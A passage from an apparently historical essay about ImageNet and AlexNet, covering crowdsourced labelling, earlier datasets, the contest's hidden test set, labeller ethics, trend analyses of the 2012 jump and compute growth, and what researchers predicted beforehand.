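| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the threshold were 0.95, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. The published procedure had no fixed number of people looking at each image. The journalist Timothy Lee writes in Understanding AI that there were three, which may be about right as an average.

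A separate group of people then checked images from 80 synsets and found that 99.7% were correct on average. An image counted as correct if the object appeared anywhere in it, since the team encouraged workers to accept images however cluttered the scene was. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) cites later research that found many images had several valid labels as a result. This strawberry-and-apple problem led the contest's organisers to allow five guesses.

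### Eighteen years or two

Li first planned to pay Princeton students to do the checking. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides on the project's history, show the calculation that ended this plan. They assumed 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidates for each, three checks per image and a speed of two images per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600,000,000 seconds

That is about 19 years. Lee puts the estimate at more than 18 years and says that Mechanical Turk cut it to two. These figures are not directly comparable. The 19 years are the labour of one person working non-stop, which the slide divides by the number of people working, whereas two years is the calendar time it took with thousands of people sharing the work. The estimate was also for nearly twice as many categories as ImageNet ended up with.

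A hundred students working ten hours a week could have done the work in a little over three years. The bigger obstacle was money, because about 167,000 hours of work would have cost nearly $1.7 million at, say, $10 an hour. The team also considered having an algorithm sort the images first, but then the labels would have been only as good as the algorithms of the day.

According to the lecture slides *How Crowdsourcing Enabled Computer Vision*, the solution came up by chance, when a graduate student asked Li in a hallway whether she had heard of Mechanical Turk. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

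By the autumn of 2011, ImageNet had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. Two years earlier, Deng and colleagues had planned for about 50 million images in some 50,000 categories, so the finished database had 28% of the planned images and 44% of the planned categories. AlexNet's main 2012 entry used only 1.2 million of those images for training, less than a tenth of the database.

### The other people on the project

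Jia Deng, the first author of the 2009 paper, was Fei-Fei Li's doctoral student and worked out the cost of student labour with her. Their co-authors were Wei Dong, Richard Socher, Li-Jia Li and Kai Li, a Princeton professor who led the project jointly with Fei-Fei Li. She began her 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, by describing ImageNet as "team work" and naming ten other people, including Fellbaum and her Princeton colleague Dan Osherson under the heading "WordNet friends". Li also named a company, Dolores Lab, as the project's partner for Mechanical Turk.

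Denton and colleagues repeat a press account of a well-known part of the story, in which Fei-Fei Li's applications for federal money failed and reviewers saw her being a woman as the only point in their favour. But the acknowledgements in the 2009 paper list a National Science Foundation grant to Kai Li, along with research grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. Fei-Fei Li also had grants from Microsoft and Google. The acknowledgements do not specify how much of this money went to ImageNet, but the team did have public and corporate support.

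The contest had its own team. In a 2010 slide, Li gave Alex Berg, then at Columbia University, the title "ImageNet Challenge boss". In 2017, Li and Deng named 12 contributors to the contest, including Olga Russakovsky, lead author on the organisers' history.

### Earlier collections of images and speech

Li and Deng list about twenty predecessors of ImageNet under the heading "Hardly the First Image Dataset". One was Caltech 101, which Li had made with Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona in 2003. It had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and Li spent a few months checking the images herself. Other researchers began training their systems on it and comparing scores, so she had already seen a shared dataset become a benchmark.

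Fergus, Antonio Torralba and William Freeman published Tiny Images in 2008, before ImageNet came out. They made it by sending the words in WordNet to image search engines. It had 80 million pictures, more than five times as many as ImageNet would ever have, but they were only 32 pixels square and nobody had checked them. Deng and colleagues estimated that 10% to 25% were clean. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs on which both IDSIA and Krizhevsky tested their networks, is a hand-labelled selection from Tiny Images.

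Lee quotes Li as saying that before ImageNet, "people did not believe in data". That goes too far, since another group had relied on very large collections a year before ImageNet. Li's team was more unusual in wanting large images that people had checked, and it had some evidence that this would help. Deng and colleagues tried to recognise 16 kinds of animal by comparing each new picture with the most similar ones in the database. Checked images gave better results than unchecked ones. A more advanced method that used full-size images did better still, but its accuracy fell when the team limited it to 100 images per category.

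The model for the contest was the much smaller PASCAL VOC, which a European research network ran from 2005 to 2012. Li and Deng call it "Our Inspiration". The first ImageNet contest ran alongside it in 2010. PASCAL VOC's main organisers included Mark Everingham, who died in 2012, and the Oxford vision researcher Andrew Zisserman.

Speech researchers also relied on data that other people had collected, much of it with public money. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, sponsored TIMIT and Switchboard. In the 1980s, Texas Instruments recorded 630 Americans reading ten sentences each for TIMIT, and researchers at MIT transcribed the recordings. The federal standards agency now called NIST prepared them for distribution. Texas Instruments later collected the Switchboard telephone calls, around 1990. Graduate students could test a deep network on speech in 2009 partly because a government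 agency had paid for labelled recordings two decades earlier.

### What the hidden test set added

When a laboratory downloads a dataset and reports its own score, it chooses which images to hold back for testing, runs its own versions of rival methods and decides when to stop adjusting its system. Each of these steps can make the result look better, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Luccioni and Crawford point out that the full ImageNet database had no standard division into training and test images, so researchers typically tested on their own random selection. Two teams could therefore both report an error rate "on ImageNet" after using different test images.

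The contest removed most of these choices. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers followed PASCAL VOC in combining a public dataset with a yearly competition and workshop. They released about 1.2 million labelled images for training and another 50,000 that teams could use to check their progress. They also released the test images (100,000 in 2012) but kept the labels secret. Teams sent in their predicted labels, and the organisers scored them all with the same program.

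The training images came from ImageNet. The organisers gathered the test images separately, using the same procedure, so nobody could find the answers by searching the public database.

The contest made the results comparable and left sceptics with fewer objections. It was hard to argue that the Toronto team had chosen easy images, adjusted its network to the answers or set up weak versions of its rivals' methods. A vision researcher in Florence could still argue that ImageNet was a poor test of vision, or that one win proved little.

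The Switchboard result of 2011 lacked this protection. NIST had run blind evaluations of telephone speech recognition, and the Microsoft team tested its network on recordings from the 2000 and 2003 evaluations. But by 2011 the correct transcripts had been available for years, and the team calculated its own scores.

A hidden test set still measures performance only on images of the same kind. Luccioni and Crawford report that in 2019 another group collected 10,000 new images by ImageNet's original procedure, and that leading systems did worse on them than on the old ones. They attribute the drop partly to overfitting and partly to slightly harder images. The drop is a reason to be cautious about the exact error rates, but much less reason to doubt a ten-point gap between systems given the same test in the same year.

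### The labellers

The ImageNet team did not disclose how much it paid the labellers. Denton and colleagues, who examined 15 papers, talks, slides and articles about ImageNet and related datasets, also found no breakdown of the workers by country and no information about their age, sex or education. The researchers' sources included no texts by the workers, mostly because few exist.

The team knew the arrangement might look bad. Li's 2010 talk included a slide on whether the project was "exploiting chained prisoners", next to a cartoon of a tired convict. Li defended the project with figures from Panos Ipeirotis of New York University, who had found that most Mechanical Turk workers used it to supplement a full-time job and that most made less than $100 a week. These figures covered the platform as a whole. Estimates put average earnings there at just under $2 an hour, but ImageNet's tasks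 may have paid more or less.

Denton and colleagues also argue that the method made the workers invisible. Li's team assumed that everyone recognises objects at a glance and in much the same way. On that assumption, workers are interchangeable, a majority vote can settle disagreements, and there is little reason to record who the workers are or how they reached their answers.

The assumption seems reasonable for most objects. Whether a photograph contains a whippet doesn't depend much on who is looking, although a majority of people who know little about dogs can still be wrong. The voting rule also required more votes for harder categories.

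The assumption is much weaker for categories of people. WordNet supplied labels such as "debtor", "snob" and "alcoholic", which nobody can verify from a photograph. After public criticism in 2019, the team cut the categories of people from 2,832 to 158. The contest had only three (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so this problem hardly affects AlexNet's 16.4% result. However, the 15.3% entry drew on the full 2011 database, including its categories of people.

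The 2009 paper thanks three colleagues and its anonymous reviewers, but not the workers. Li and Deng's 2017 slides do credit them, in a closing list that names 34 contributors, friends and advisers, including Li and Deng themselves, followed by "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". Naming all 49,000 would have been impractical, but the researchers could have published the workers' rate of pay.

Smits and Wevers (2021) make a similar criticism of image datasets in general, arguing that they gain their influence by obscuring their creators' subjective choices and the long hours crowd workers put in. Luccioni and Crawford draw attention to the people in the photographs. About 17% of the contest's images contain at least one face, and none of those people had agreed to be in the dataset.

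### Was Li a lone visionary?

Writers who want to correct the Toronto-centred story often credit Li, as some prize committees have done. This is an improvement, but a version in which she built ImageNet alone also leaves people out. Lee comes close to this version when he calls her one of three visionaries. He mentions Deng and the Mechanical Turk workers, but refers to Fellbaum only as "a Princeton colleague" and omits Kai Li and Berg.

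Li's defenders have a good case that ImageNet would probably have failed without her persistence. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far, and senior colleagues at Princeton advised her against the project. Her laboratory was short of money for two years, and the 2009 conference accepted the finished work as a poster instead of a talk. The first two contests brought only small improvements, but she held a third. Much of this comes from her memoir and interviews, but the small improvements are in the published results.

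Without Li, vision researchers in 2012 might have had to choose between Tiny Images, which was large but crude, and the smaller, more careful PASCAL VOC. Someone else might have combined WordNet, search engines and Mechanical Turk a few years later, since all three were available to other researchers. Li's persistence can therefore explain why ImageNet was ready by 2012, but building it still took a large group of people.

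Li, Deng and their co-authors did not foresee how people would use ImageNet. They presented WordNet's hierarchy as one of its great strengths, and showed that a simple program could classify images better by using the hierarchy. Eight years later, Li and Deng acknowledged that relatively few researchers had used it, and that most still trained on about a million of the images.

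## How abrupt was the change when it is measured?

AlexNet was a large jump over earlier progress in the contest's yearly results, but the estimated size of the jump depends heavily on how one draws a trend through very few data points. Records of computing power and of researchers' careers add evidence about when the wider change began and how quickly it spread.

### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* is part of a project on discontinuities, or jumps ahead of a past trend. The group measures a jump by how many years progress at the earlier rate would have taken to reach the same point. It tested whether AlexNet's jump exceeded ten years.

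The winning error rate fell 2.4 points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. Another fall of that size would have given 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's rate was 16.4%, which is 7.0 points lower, or about three years of further progress at 2.4 points a year.

A straight line is a doubtful model for an error rate, since this one would drop below zero by 2022. AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error more plausible, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. If the logarithm follows a straight line, systems remove the same share of the remaining errors each year. The reciprocal is the number of images a system handles per mistake. It was 3.5 in 2010 and 3.9 in 2011, and extending that line gives 4.2 for 2012, when AlexNet reached 6.1.

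The same calculation works on any of these scales. If f is the error itself, its logarithm or its reciprocal, then

years ahead = (f(16.4) − f(25.8)) / (f(25.8) − f(28.2)) − 1

The fraction compares AlexNet's improvement on the 2011 winner with the previous year's improvement. Subtracting 1 accounts for the year between the 2011 winner and AlexNet. The middle row below reproduces the group's answers of about 3, 4 and 6 years. The other two rows repeat the calculation with the 2011 score one point lower or higher.

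| Winning error in 2011 | Years ahead, raw error | Years ahead, logarithm | Years ahead, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% (hypothetical) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8% (hypothetical) | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

Raising the 2011 score by one point changes the first answer from 2.9 to 6.4 years, and lowering it by one point changes it to 1.5. The higher score also takes the reciprocal past the ten-year mark, which would reverse the group's verdict. A one-point difference is easy to imagine, because the organisers had replaced almost a third of the categories in 2011 and only four teams entered that year. The second-best team had an error rate of 31.0%, so if the Xerox team had not entered, the winning error would have risen between 2010 and 2011 and there would have been no progress to extrapolate.

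AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous". Its finding that the jump was under ten years is correct for the method it used, but two results are too few to give much confidence in any figure.

AlexNet looks more exceptional against another reasonable baseline, the progress of systems with hand-designed features. The best of these had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 26.2% in 2012, an improvement of one point a year. AlexNet's error rate was 9.8 points lower than the 2012 figure, so at that pace the older methods would have needed almost ten more years to match it. The estimate rises to about 13 years using the logarithm of the error rate and about 17 using its reciprocal. This baseline also rests on two results, and it measures AlexNet's lead over its rivals instead of its lead over an earlier forecast.

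A calculation that stops at AlexNet can detect a jump but not a lasting change of speed, so the scores after 2012 matter too. Using only the supplied data, the 2013 winner had an error rate of 11.7% and the 2014 winner 6.7%. The straight line from 2010 and 2011 would have reached 18.6% by 2014. The lead over the trend therefore grew from three years with AlexNet to five by 2014, or from four to twelve on the logarithmic scale. Some of this came from extra effort, since 24 teams took part in 2013 and 36 in 2014, compared with 21 in the first three years together. Even so, the faster pace after AlexNet looks at least as important as the jump itself.

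### Images and speech compared

Image and speech recognition systems make different kinds of errors, but their progress can be roughly compared by the percentage drop in errors. AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up. Microsoft's deep network for speech came earlier, in 2011, and made 32% fewer errors on telephone conversations than a standard system trained on the same recordings. By this measure, the two advances were about the same size.

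However, the baselines differed in strength. AlexNet beat the best rival in an open contest, whereas Microsoft's network only tied the best older system. The ImageNet result is therefore stronger evidence of a sudden advance over the best existing results.

Whether a 37% reduction in errors is abrupt depends on how fast errors were already falling. It would be unremarkable in a field where errors usually fall by a third each year. But the 2011 ImageNet winner had made only 9% fewer errors than the 2010 winner, so the 37% reduction in 2012 was about four times the previous year's improvement.

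### When did the deep learning era begin?

Computing power offers a much longer record than the contest. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a system's final training run. They then fitted straight lines to its logarithm. If the logarithm to base 10 rises by b each year, the doubling time in months is

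12 × log₁₀(2) / b

They ran the fit with the deep learning era starting in 2010 and again with it starting in 2012.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 1952 to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 |

Growth sped up from about 1.5-fold a year to more than fourfold. This holds whichever date one uses, because only seven of the systems are from 2010 or 2011 and the slope of the later line depends mostly on the other 91.

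That makes the finding about growth robust, but it also means that these figures can't be used to determine when the era began. Sevilla and colleagues write that the start date is "not clear" and that they see no noticeable jump between the two eras. They prefer 2010 on historical grounds, because they found systems before AlexNet that had some or all of its main features: large size and depth, training on GPUs, and much better performance than older methods.

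These include Raina's 2009 network, which was larger than AlexNet, and IDSIA's networks, which had up to nine hidden layers. On performance, they cite IDSIA's results on images and a 2010 language system by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues that beat all its competitors on a task using the Wall Street Journal. They say that drastic improvements over earlier results are not rare in machine learning.

Sevilla and colleagues also conclude that most speech researchers came to favour deep networks between 2009 and early 2012. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton organised a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition, and suggested that the field would need "deep architectures with efficient learning algorithms". By 2012 four leading speech groups had published a joint article in favour of deep networks. The products already in use by then support the conclusion, but the workshop and the article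 are weaker evidence of what most researchers believed, because Hinton, Deng and Yu were leading advocates of the approach and helped to produce both.

The case for 2010 is therefore based on when the ingredients were in place and had begun to work. It is compatible with dating the change in most vision researchers' methods to 2012 or 2013. Sevilla and colleagues call their choice a guess and the question "up for reasonable debate".

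The team estimates that most of its compute figures are accurate to within a factor of about two, which matters little over a range of many powers of ten. The selection of systems is a bigger concern, because it favours notable work described in academic papers and includes only 19 systems from before 2010, about one every three years. With so few, even perfectly accurate estimates would probably not show whether growth sped up in 2010 or 2012.

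### Why an earlier study found 3.4 months

The best-known earlier estimate shows much faster growth. In *AI and Compute*, a 2018 study for OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez looked at 15 systems starting with AlexNet and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, compute would grow nearly 400,000-fold over the five and a quarter years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a game-playing program from December 2017. If it doubled every 5.7 months, it would grow about 2,000-fold.

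The doubling time depends on where the measured period ends, even when the starting point is always AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues tested this by running their own, larger dataset over different periods. From AlexNet to AlphaZero, their 31 systems had a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the OpenAI figure. From AlexNet to February 2022, with 93 systems, it was 5.7 months.

In the last years covered by the OpenAI study, some companies began spending far more on individual systems than anyone had before. This started in late 2015 with the Go program AlphaGo. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, cost $35 million by one estimate. A few such systems at the end of a short series make the trend line much steeper. When Sevilla and colleagues removed them and kept the same dates, the doubling time rose from 3.7 to 4.5 months.

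"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" considers two explanations for how training compute grew in the 2010s. There may have been a single trend, with a doubling time of about four months until 2017 and five afterwards. Or a separate group of systems that used far more compute may have split off in 2015, while compute for the rest grew at much the same rate as before. The paper favours the second explanation, partly because growth soon fell short of the single trend. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive system of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. But the researchers drew the line between "large-scale" and "regular" systems by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match it, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

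The OpenAI study also helped to make 2012 look like a sharp break in the growth of computing used to train AI models. A later addendum used ten older papers to estimate that this computing had doubled about every two years before 2012. In the combined chart, the slow trend changes to the fast one exactly where the two samples meet. The acceleration is real, since it also appears in the larger dataset, but its date in the chart was determined by the choice to join the samples at AlexNet.

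### Letting the data choose the date

A researcher can instead fit a line with a bend and let the data decide where the bend goes. In its simplest form, such a line is

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

where t is time and τ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before that date and b + c after it. The computer tries different values of τ and keeps the one that brings the line closest to the data.

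The research group Epoch AI used this approach on recent systems. Its Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The group's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. April 2024 is the best-fitting value of τ, not necessarily the month of a particular breakthrough.

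A bend is also only one way to describe the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and separate lines for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For the curve with a bend, the software used a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so it could return a straight line if the bend did not improve the fit enough.

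Estimates of when the change happened differ. On a later page, Epoch AI starts the faster trend with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and puts it at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration to October 2024 on a separate measure by the research organisation METR, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, uses a fitted line to date the change to February or March 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. The choice of date therefore affects which explanation looks plausible.

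Epoch AI warns in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that its method assumes a single bend in the trend, while real accelerations may be more gradual. Researchers had many more systems and scores to work with in 2024 than in 2012, yet the fitted dates still differ by more than half a year. The older record is too sparse for this method to be much better at distinguishing a change in 2010 from one in 2012.

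### How fast researchers switched

The strongest evidence for the overnight-success story is how quickly vision researchers changed their methods. In 2012, six teams entered the image classification contest, and AlexNet was the only deep network. A year later there were 18 teams, the vast majority used deep convolutional networks, and half beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. Among them were Oxford, which cut its error rate from 27.0% to 15.2%, and Amsterdam, which went from 29.6% to 14.3%. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reports that by 2014 nearly all submissions were deep learning models.

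The switch took a little longer in object detection, where a system has to find every object in an image that is one of 200 kinds. When the contest added this task in 2013, the Amsterdam team won mainly with hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. Two years is still very fast for a field to replace its standard approach, and histories that stress gradual progress should include that.

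Research as a whole may have changed more slowly than contest entries did. Competitors wanted to win, could see which method scored best, and had access to the fast convolution code that the Toronto team had released. A researcher working on a problem without a leaderboard had less reason to switch quickly.

Dotan and Milli argue that the 2012 contest changed researchers' idea of progress as well as their choice of method. More of them came to believe that progress would come from bigger datasets and more computing power, the conditions in which deep networks do best. On this view, the rapid spread of deep learning partly reflects a new preference for tests that suited it.

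The argument is stronger for what followed the contest than for the contest itself. The 2012 entrants had the same training images, and the organisers had chosen the dataset and the scoring rule two years before AlexNet competed. Teams using older methods had accepted these conditions and lost by a wide margin. But winning on a million labelled photographs did not show that deep networks would be best where data were scarce or where people needed to understand how a system reached its answer. If researchers then paid less attention to such problems, the number of researchers using deep learning would make its advantage over the alternatives look more complete than it was.

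### Careers in machine learning

The most detailed evidence on machine-learning researchers in general comes from *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026). It covers 5,359 people who published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS (then called NIPS), the field's two main conferences in those years. It tracks their papers at both conferences until 2022.

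For each researcher and year, a language model compared the new papers with the person's earlier ones and gave a similarity score from 0 to 100, which the study calls persistence. Impact is the average citation rank of the year's papers, also from 0 to 100, among all papers from the same conference and year. The central equation, leaving out the adjustments for co-authors and past performance, is

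impact = β₁ · persistence + β₂ · persistence · after + αᵢ + γₜ

The variable "after" is 0 up to 2012 and 1 from 2013. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between researchers, and γₜ accounts for whatever affected everyone in a given year. The important number is β₂, which measures how the link between persistence and impact changed.

After 2012, a researcher whose new papers were ten points more similar to their old ones ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations (a coefficient of −0.177). The same difference was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, so researchers who stayed with familiar work tended to publish more but get less attention for each paper.

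Bao and colleagues chose 2013 as the first year of the shift because AlexNet is its "widely acknowledged starting point", citing the 2015 *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton among others. The equation can show that the years after that boundary differed on average from the years before it. But a gradual change, or one that started in 2016, could also make the averages differ, so the result doesn't independently confirm the 2013 date, which the study assumed.

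The study also includes a better test of timing, which replaces the single "after" term with a separate estimate for each year, relative to 2012. The citation penalty for persistence was close to zero from 2013 to 2015. It was −0.163 in 2016 and then grew unevenly to −0.276 in 2022. Bao and colleagues conclude that the penalty built up gradually over the decade.

The yearly estimates are too imprecise to establish this firmly. The 2014 estimate is 0.048 with a standard error of 0.120, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.28, which includes the average penalty for the whole period. Only the 2022 estimate is clearly different from zero by itself. The pattern suggests that what these conferences rewarded changed slowly, but an early change is still possible.

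Everyone in the study's group qualified by publishing in 2012 or earlier, and nobody had to publish again. The number of researchers observed each year would therefore have dropped after 2012 even without AlexNet, so the fall from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 is not by itself evidence of a sudden exodus.

The penalty is a correlation, and it arises partly because papers on declining topics attract fewer citations whoever writes them. When Bao and colleagues compared papers only with others on the same topic in the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. In a separate analysis of 926 matched pairs, the more persistent researchers ranked about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Persistent researchers also weren't necessarily resisting deep learning. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2005 and carried on would score as highly persistent,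 and researchers whose earlier work was closer to deep learning tended to change direction slightly less.

A more direct sign of early adoption comes from ICLR, a conference that LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013 for deep learning. Only 65 of the 5,359 researchers submitted a paper in its first year, but they accounted for about two-thirds of all submissions. From 2013 to 2017, ICLR papers made up 6.8% of the group's output. These figures understate the use of deep learning, since researchers could also publish such work at the two older conferences, whose topics moved closer to ICLR's over the decade. But they fit a slower change than the one in the ImageNet contest, where most entrants had switched within a year.

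## Who expected the result, and who was surprised?

Vision researchers changed their methods so quickly after 2012 that the result can look like a surprise to everyone, and the overnight-success story's fifth claim includes the idea that nobody expected it. What people wrote or said before October 2012 is better evidence on this than what they remembered later. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes people remember more confidence than they had. The wish to tell a good story has the opposite effect, because a win is more dramatic if nobody saw it coming.

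Exactly what they expected also matters, because someone could be sure that deep networks would eventually win and still have no idea where, when or by how much.

### Predictions from before the contest

The earliest predictions are from 2009, and they gave no date and named no benchmark. That June, Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Kai Yu ran a workshop on learning layers of features at ICML, a machine-learning conference in Montreal. Their *Call for Abstracts* invited work on real-world applications and listed natural scenes and object recognition first, before speech and language. So leading neural-network researchers were aiming at image recognition three years before AlexNet. Kai Yu worked for NEC, whose joint team with the University of Illinois won the first ImageNet contest in 2010 with hand-designed features.

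Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton organised a NeurIPS workshop on speech later in 2009. *Deep Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications* called for deep architectures, and its prediction was more about depth than about neural networks. The organisers' examples of earlier attempts were mostly elaborations of the hidden Markov model, and they complained that nobody had a systematic way to train such systems. They gave no date or expected gain.

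By January 2012 the Bing and Switchboard results were out, but Yu, Hinton, Morgan and colleagues (2012) were still cautious in *Introduction to the Special Section on Deep Learning for Speech and Language Processing*. They hoped the five papers they had chosen would "stimulate interest", and stressed that deep models had existed for decades. They also didn't agree on how important depth was. In one of the five papers, Nelson Morgan, an editor of the section, argued that making each layer wider mattered at least as much as adding layers.

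Li Deng of Microsoft made the boldest forecast, in a mid-2012 keynote to researchers who identify speakers by their voices. He expected Gaussian mixtures, the standard method for scoring frames of speech, to disappear from speech recognition within three to five years, at least in industry. "If I am wrong then shoot me," he added. He did not predict how much better their replacement would perform. His forecast fits what happened at Google, which announced in 2015 that a neural network had replaced the mixtures in its Google Voice transcription service.

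Deng had good reason to be confident, because a journal had accepted the four speech groups' joint article on the gains they had already made the week before he spoke. But he also told the audience that his own team was "just stunned" by those gains. When colleagues suggested trying Switchboard, he had at first refused because it was too big. He knew that methods that work on a small vocabulary sometimes fail on a large one. With deep networks, however, the gains grew with the size of the task, and the error reductions were larger than any he knew of in about 25 years.

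An organiser of the 2009 workshop, who had backed deep architectures early, did not foresee the size of the improvement in his own field. In the same talk he mentioned image recognition as an application of deep learning, but made no forecast for it.

### What the Toronto team knew in July

The best advance evidence about ImageNet is a measurement in the paper that introduced dropout, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012). The paper appeared in July 2012, three months before the Florence workshop, and included a test on images from the 2010 contest. The first four figures below come from that paper, and the last comes from the AlexNet paper. All are top-1 errors, which count only a system's first guess, so they are much higher than the top-5 errors in the contest's results.

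| System | Top-1 error on the 2010 test images |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest | 47.2% |
| Best published result (2011) | 45.7% |
| Toronto network without dropout, July 2012 | 48.6% |
| Toronto network with dropout, July 2012 | 42.4% |
| AlexNet, as published in December 2012 | 37.5% |

The July network already had AlexNet's general plan of five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Without dropout it did worse than the 2010 winner, so that result alone gave the Toronto researchers little reason to expect a victory. With dropout, it beat the best published result by 3.3 percentage points, a 7% relative reduction in error. By the time of the AlexNet paper, the lead was 8.2 points, or 18%. Even AlexNet's builders would have predicted too small a margin if they had assumed that the July lead would hold.

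Anyone could have read the July paper, and a careful reader would have known before the contest results came out that a convolutional network was ahead on ImageNet photographs. But the result was easy to miss, because the ImageNet test takes up only part of one paragraph in a paper about a general training technique, among results on digits, speech and news articles. The team had also measured the result themselves, on test images whose labels were public, so a sceptic could reasonably wait for the blind test.

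None of these texts gives a numerical forecast for the 2012 contest. Someone may have made one in an email or a talk, but as far as the published evidence shows, no one predicted the winning margin.

### Funders and reviewers

Funding also gives a rough indication of what people expected. The July paper's acknowledgements list Canada's science research council, Google and Microsoft Research. Hinton was directing the Canadian research programme on neural networks that had begun in 2004, and Microsoft, Google and IBM all had their own speech projects. These organisations evidently thought deep networks worth paying for. But a funder can back many unlikely projects in the hope that one succeeds, so a grant doesn't show that anyone thought success likely.

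Support was not steady either. Deng told his audience that DARPA had begun a deep learning programme in 2009 and, he thought, stopped it the year before his talk. If he remembered the date correctly, the programme ended about a year before AlexNet's win, though it may have ended for reasons other than doubts about deep learning.

Some vision researchers openly resisted neural networks. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They are not neutral witnesses, and they do not name the paper. It may have been *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (2012), which LeCun and his co-authors released as a preprint in February 2012.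 Their system labelled each pixel in a picture with the kind of object it belonged to, using features that a convolutional network had learned from raw pixels. The paper appeared that June at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

By submitting such work to a vision conference, LeCun was claiming that learned features were already good enough for vision researchers to take seriously, but he was not forecasting a result on ImageNet. Vision conferences did accept some work on neural networks. IDSIA presented its convolutional networks at the field's main conference that June. In *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun (2012) described learned features for scene parsing, pedestrian detection and object classification at the same European conference where AlexNet was presented in the ImageNet workshop. Some of the vision researchers who filled the room in Florence had probably seen the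 approach several times that year.

### Why the sceptics doubted it

The winners and the sceptics describe the doubts differently. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, most vision researchers assumed that a network that learned everything from labelled examples could never classify objects in natural images. This was an objection in principle, so no intermediate result could have answered it.

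A vision researcher who had been one of the sceptics introduced the reprint in the same issue of Communications of the ACM. He writes that the mainstream of his field did not think neural networks could compete with its hand-designed features. But he had told Hinton that good results on the real-world datasets vision researchers used would change people's minds, and he likes to think their conversation helped to inspire AlexNet. He wrote this five years later, when it was flattering to have asked for the right experiment, but he was at least open to being persuaded by evidence.

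The doubt was reasonable given the evidence in 2011. Convolutional networks had read digits and cheques, recognised traffic signs better than people, and won at recognising Chinese characters, but they had not yet won on a large and varied collection of photographs. Vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR, the small-image collections on which networks did well, as "toy datasets". The former sceptic adds that neural-network researchers had put much of their effort into learning without labels, with little success on the benchmarks his field cared about. Systems using hand-designed features had won both ImageNet contests held so far.

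There was also a theoretical worry that training could stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change makes the error worse even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. Support vector machines avoid this problem, but nobody could guarantee that a big network would reach a good setting. The former sceptic wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing proof, despite a great deal of practical success.

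The weak point in the sceptics' position was the test they set. The established datasets of real photographs, such as Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC, were too small to train a large network, as the introduction in Communications of the ACM acknowledges. Before ImageNet, advocates of neural networks therefore had to choose between small pictures that the field dismissed and photographs too few to learn from. Poor results on PASCAL VOC were partly due to the size of the dataset. The speech results might have suggested this, because there the networks' advantage grew with the amount of data, but the introduction does not mention speech.

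In a comment on Timothy Lee's article in Understanding AI, a reader defends the sceptics more strongly, arguing that the conventional wisdom was right because AlexNet's components did not work until somebody combined them. This goes too far, since the cheque readers and the traffic-sign networks had already worked. But the claim is close to the truth for large photographs, and the 48.6% that the Toronto network scored without dropout supports it.

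LeCun's reviewers reportedly objected that his work didn't explain how to design a vision system. AlexNet did not refute that objection, because a network can win a contest without explaining this. Vision researchers came to care less about that kind of insight once the gap in accuracy was so large.

### Who was surprised by what

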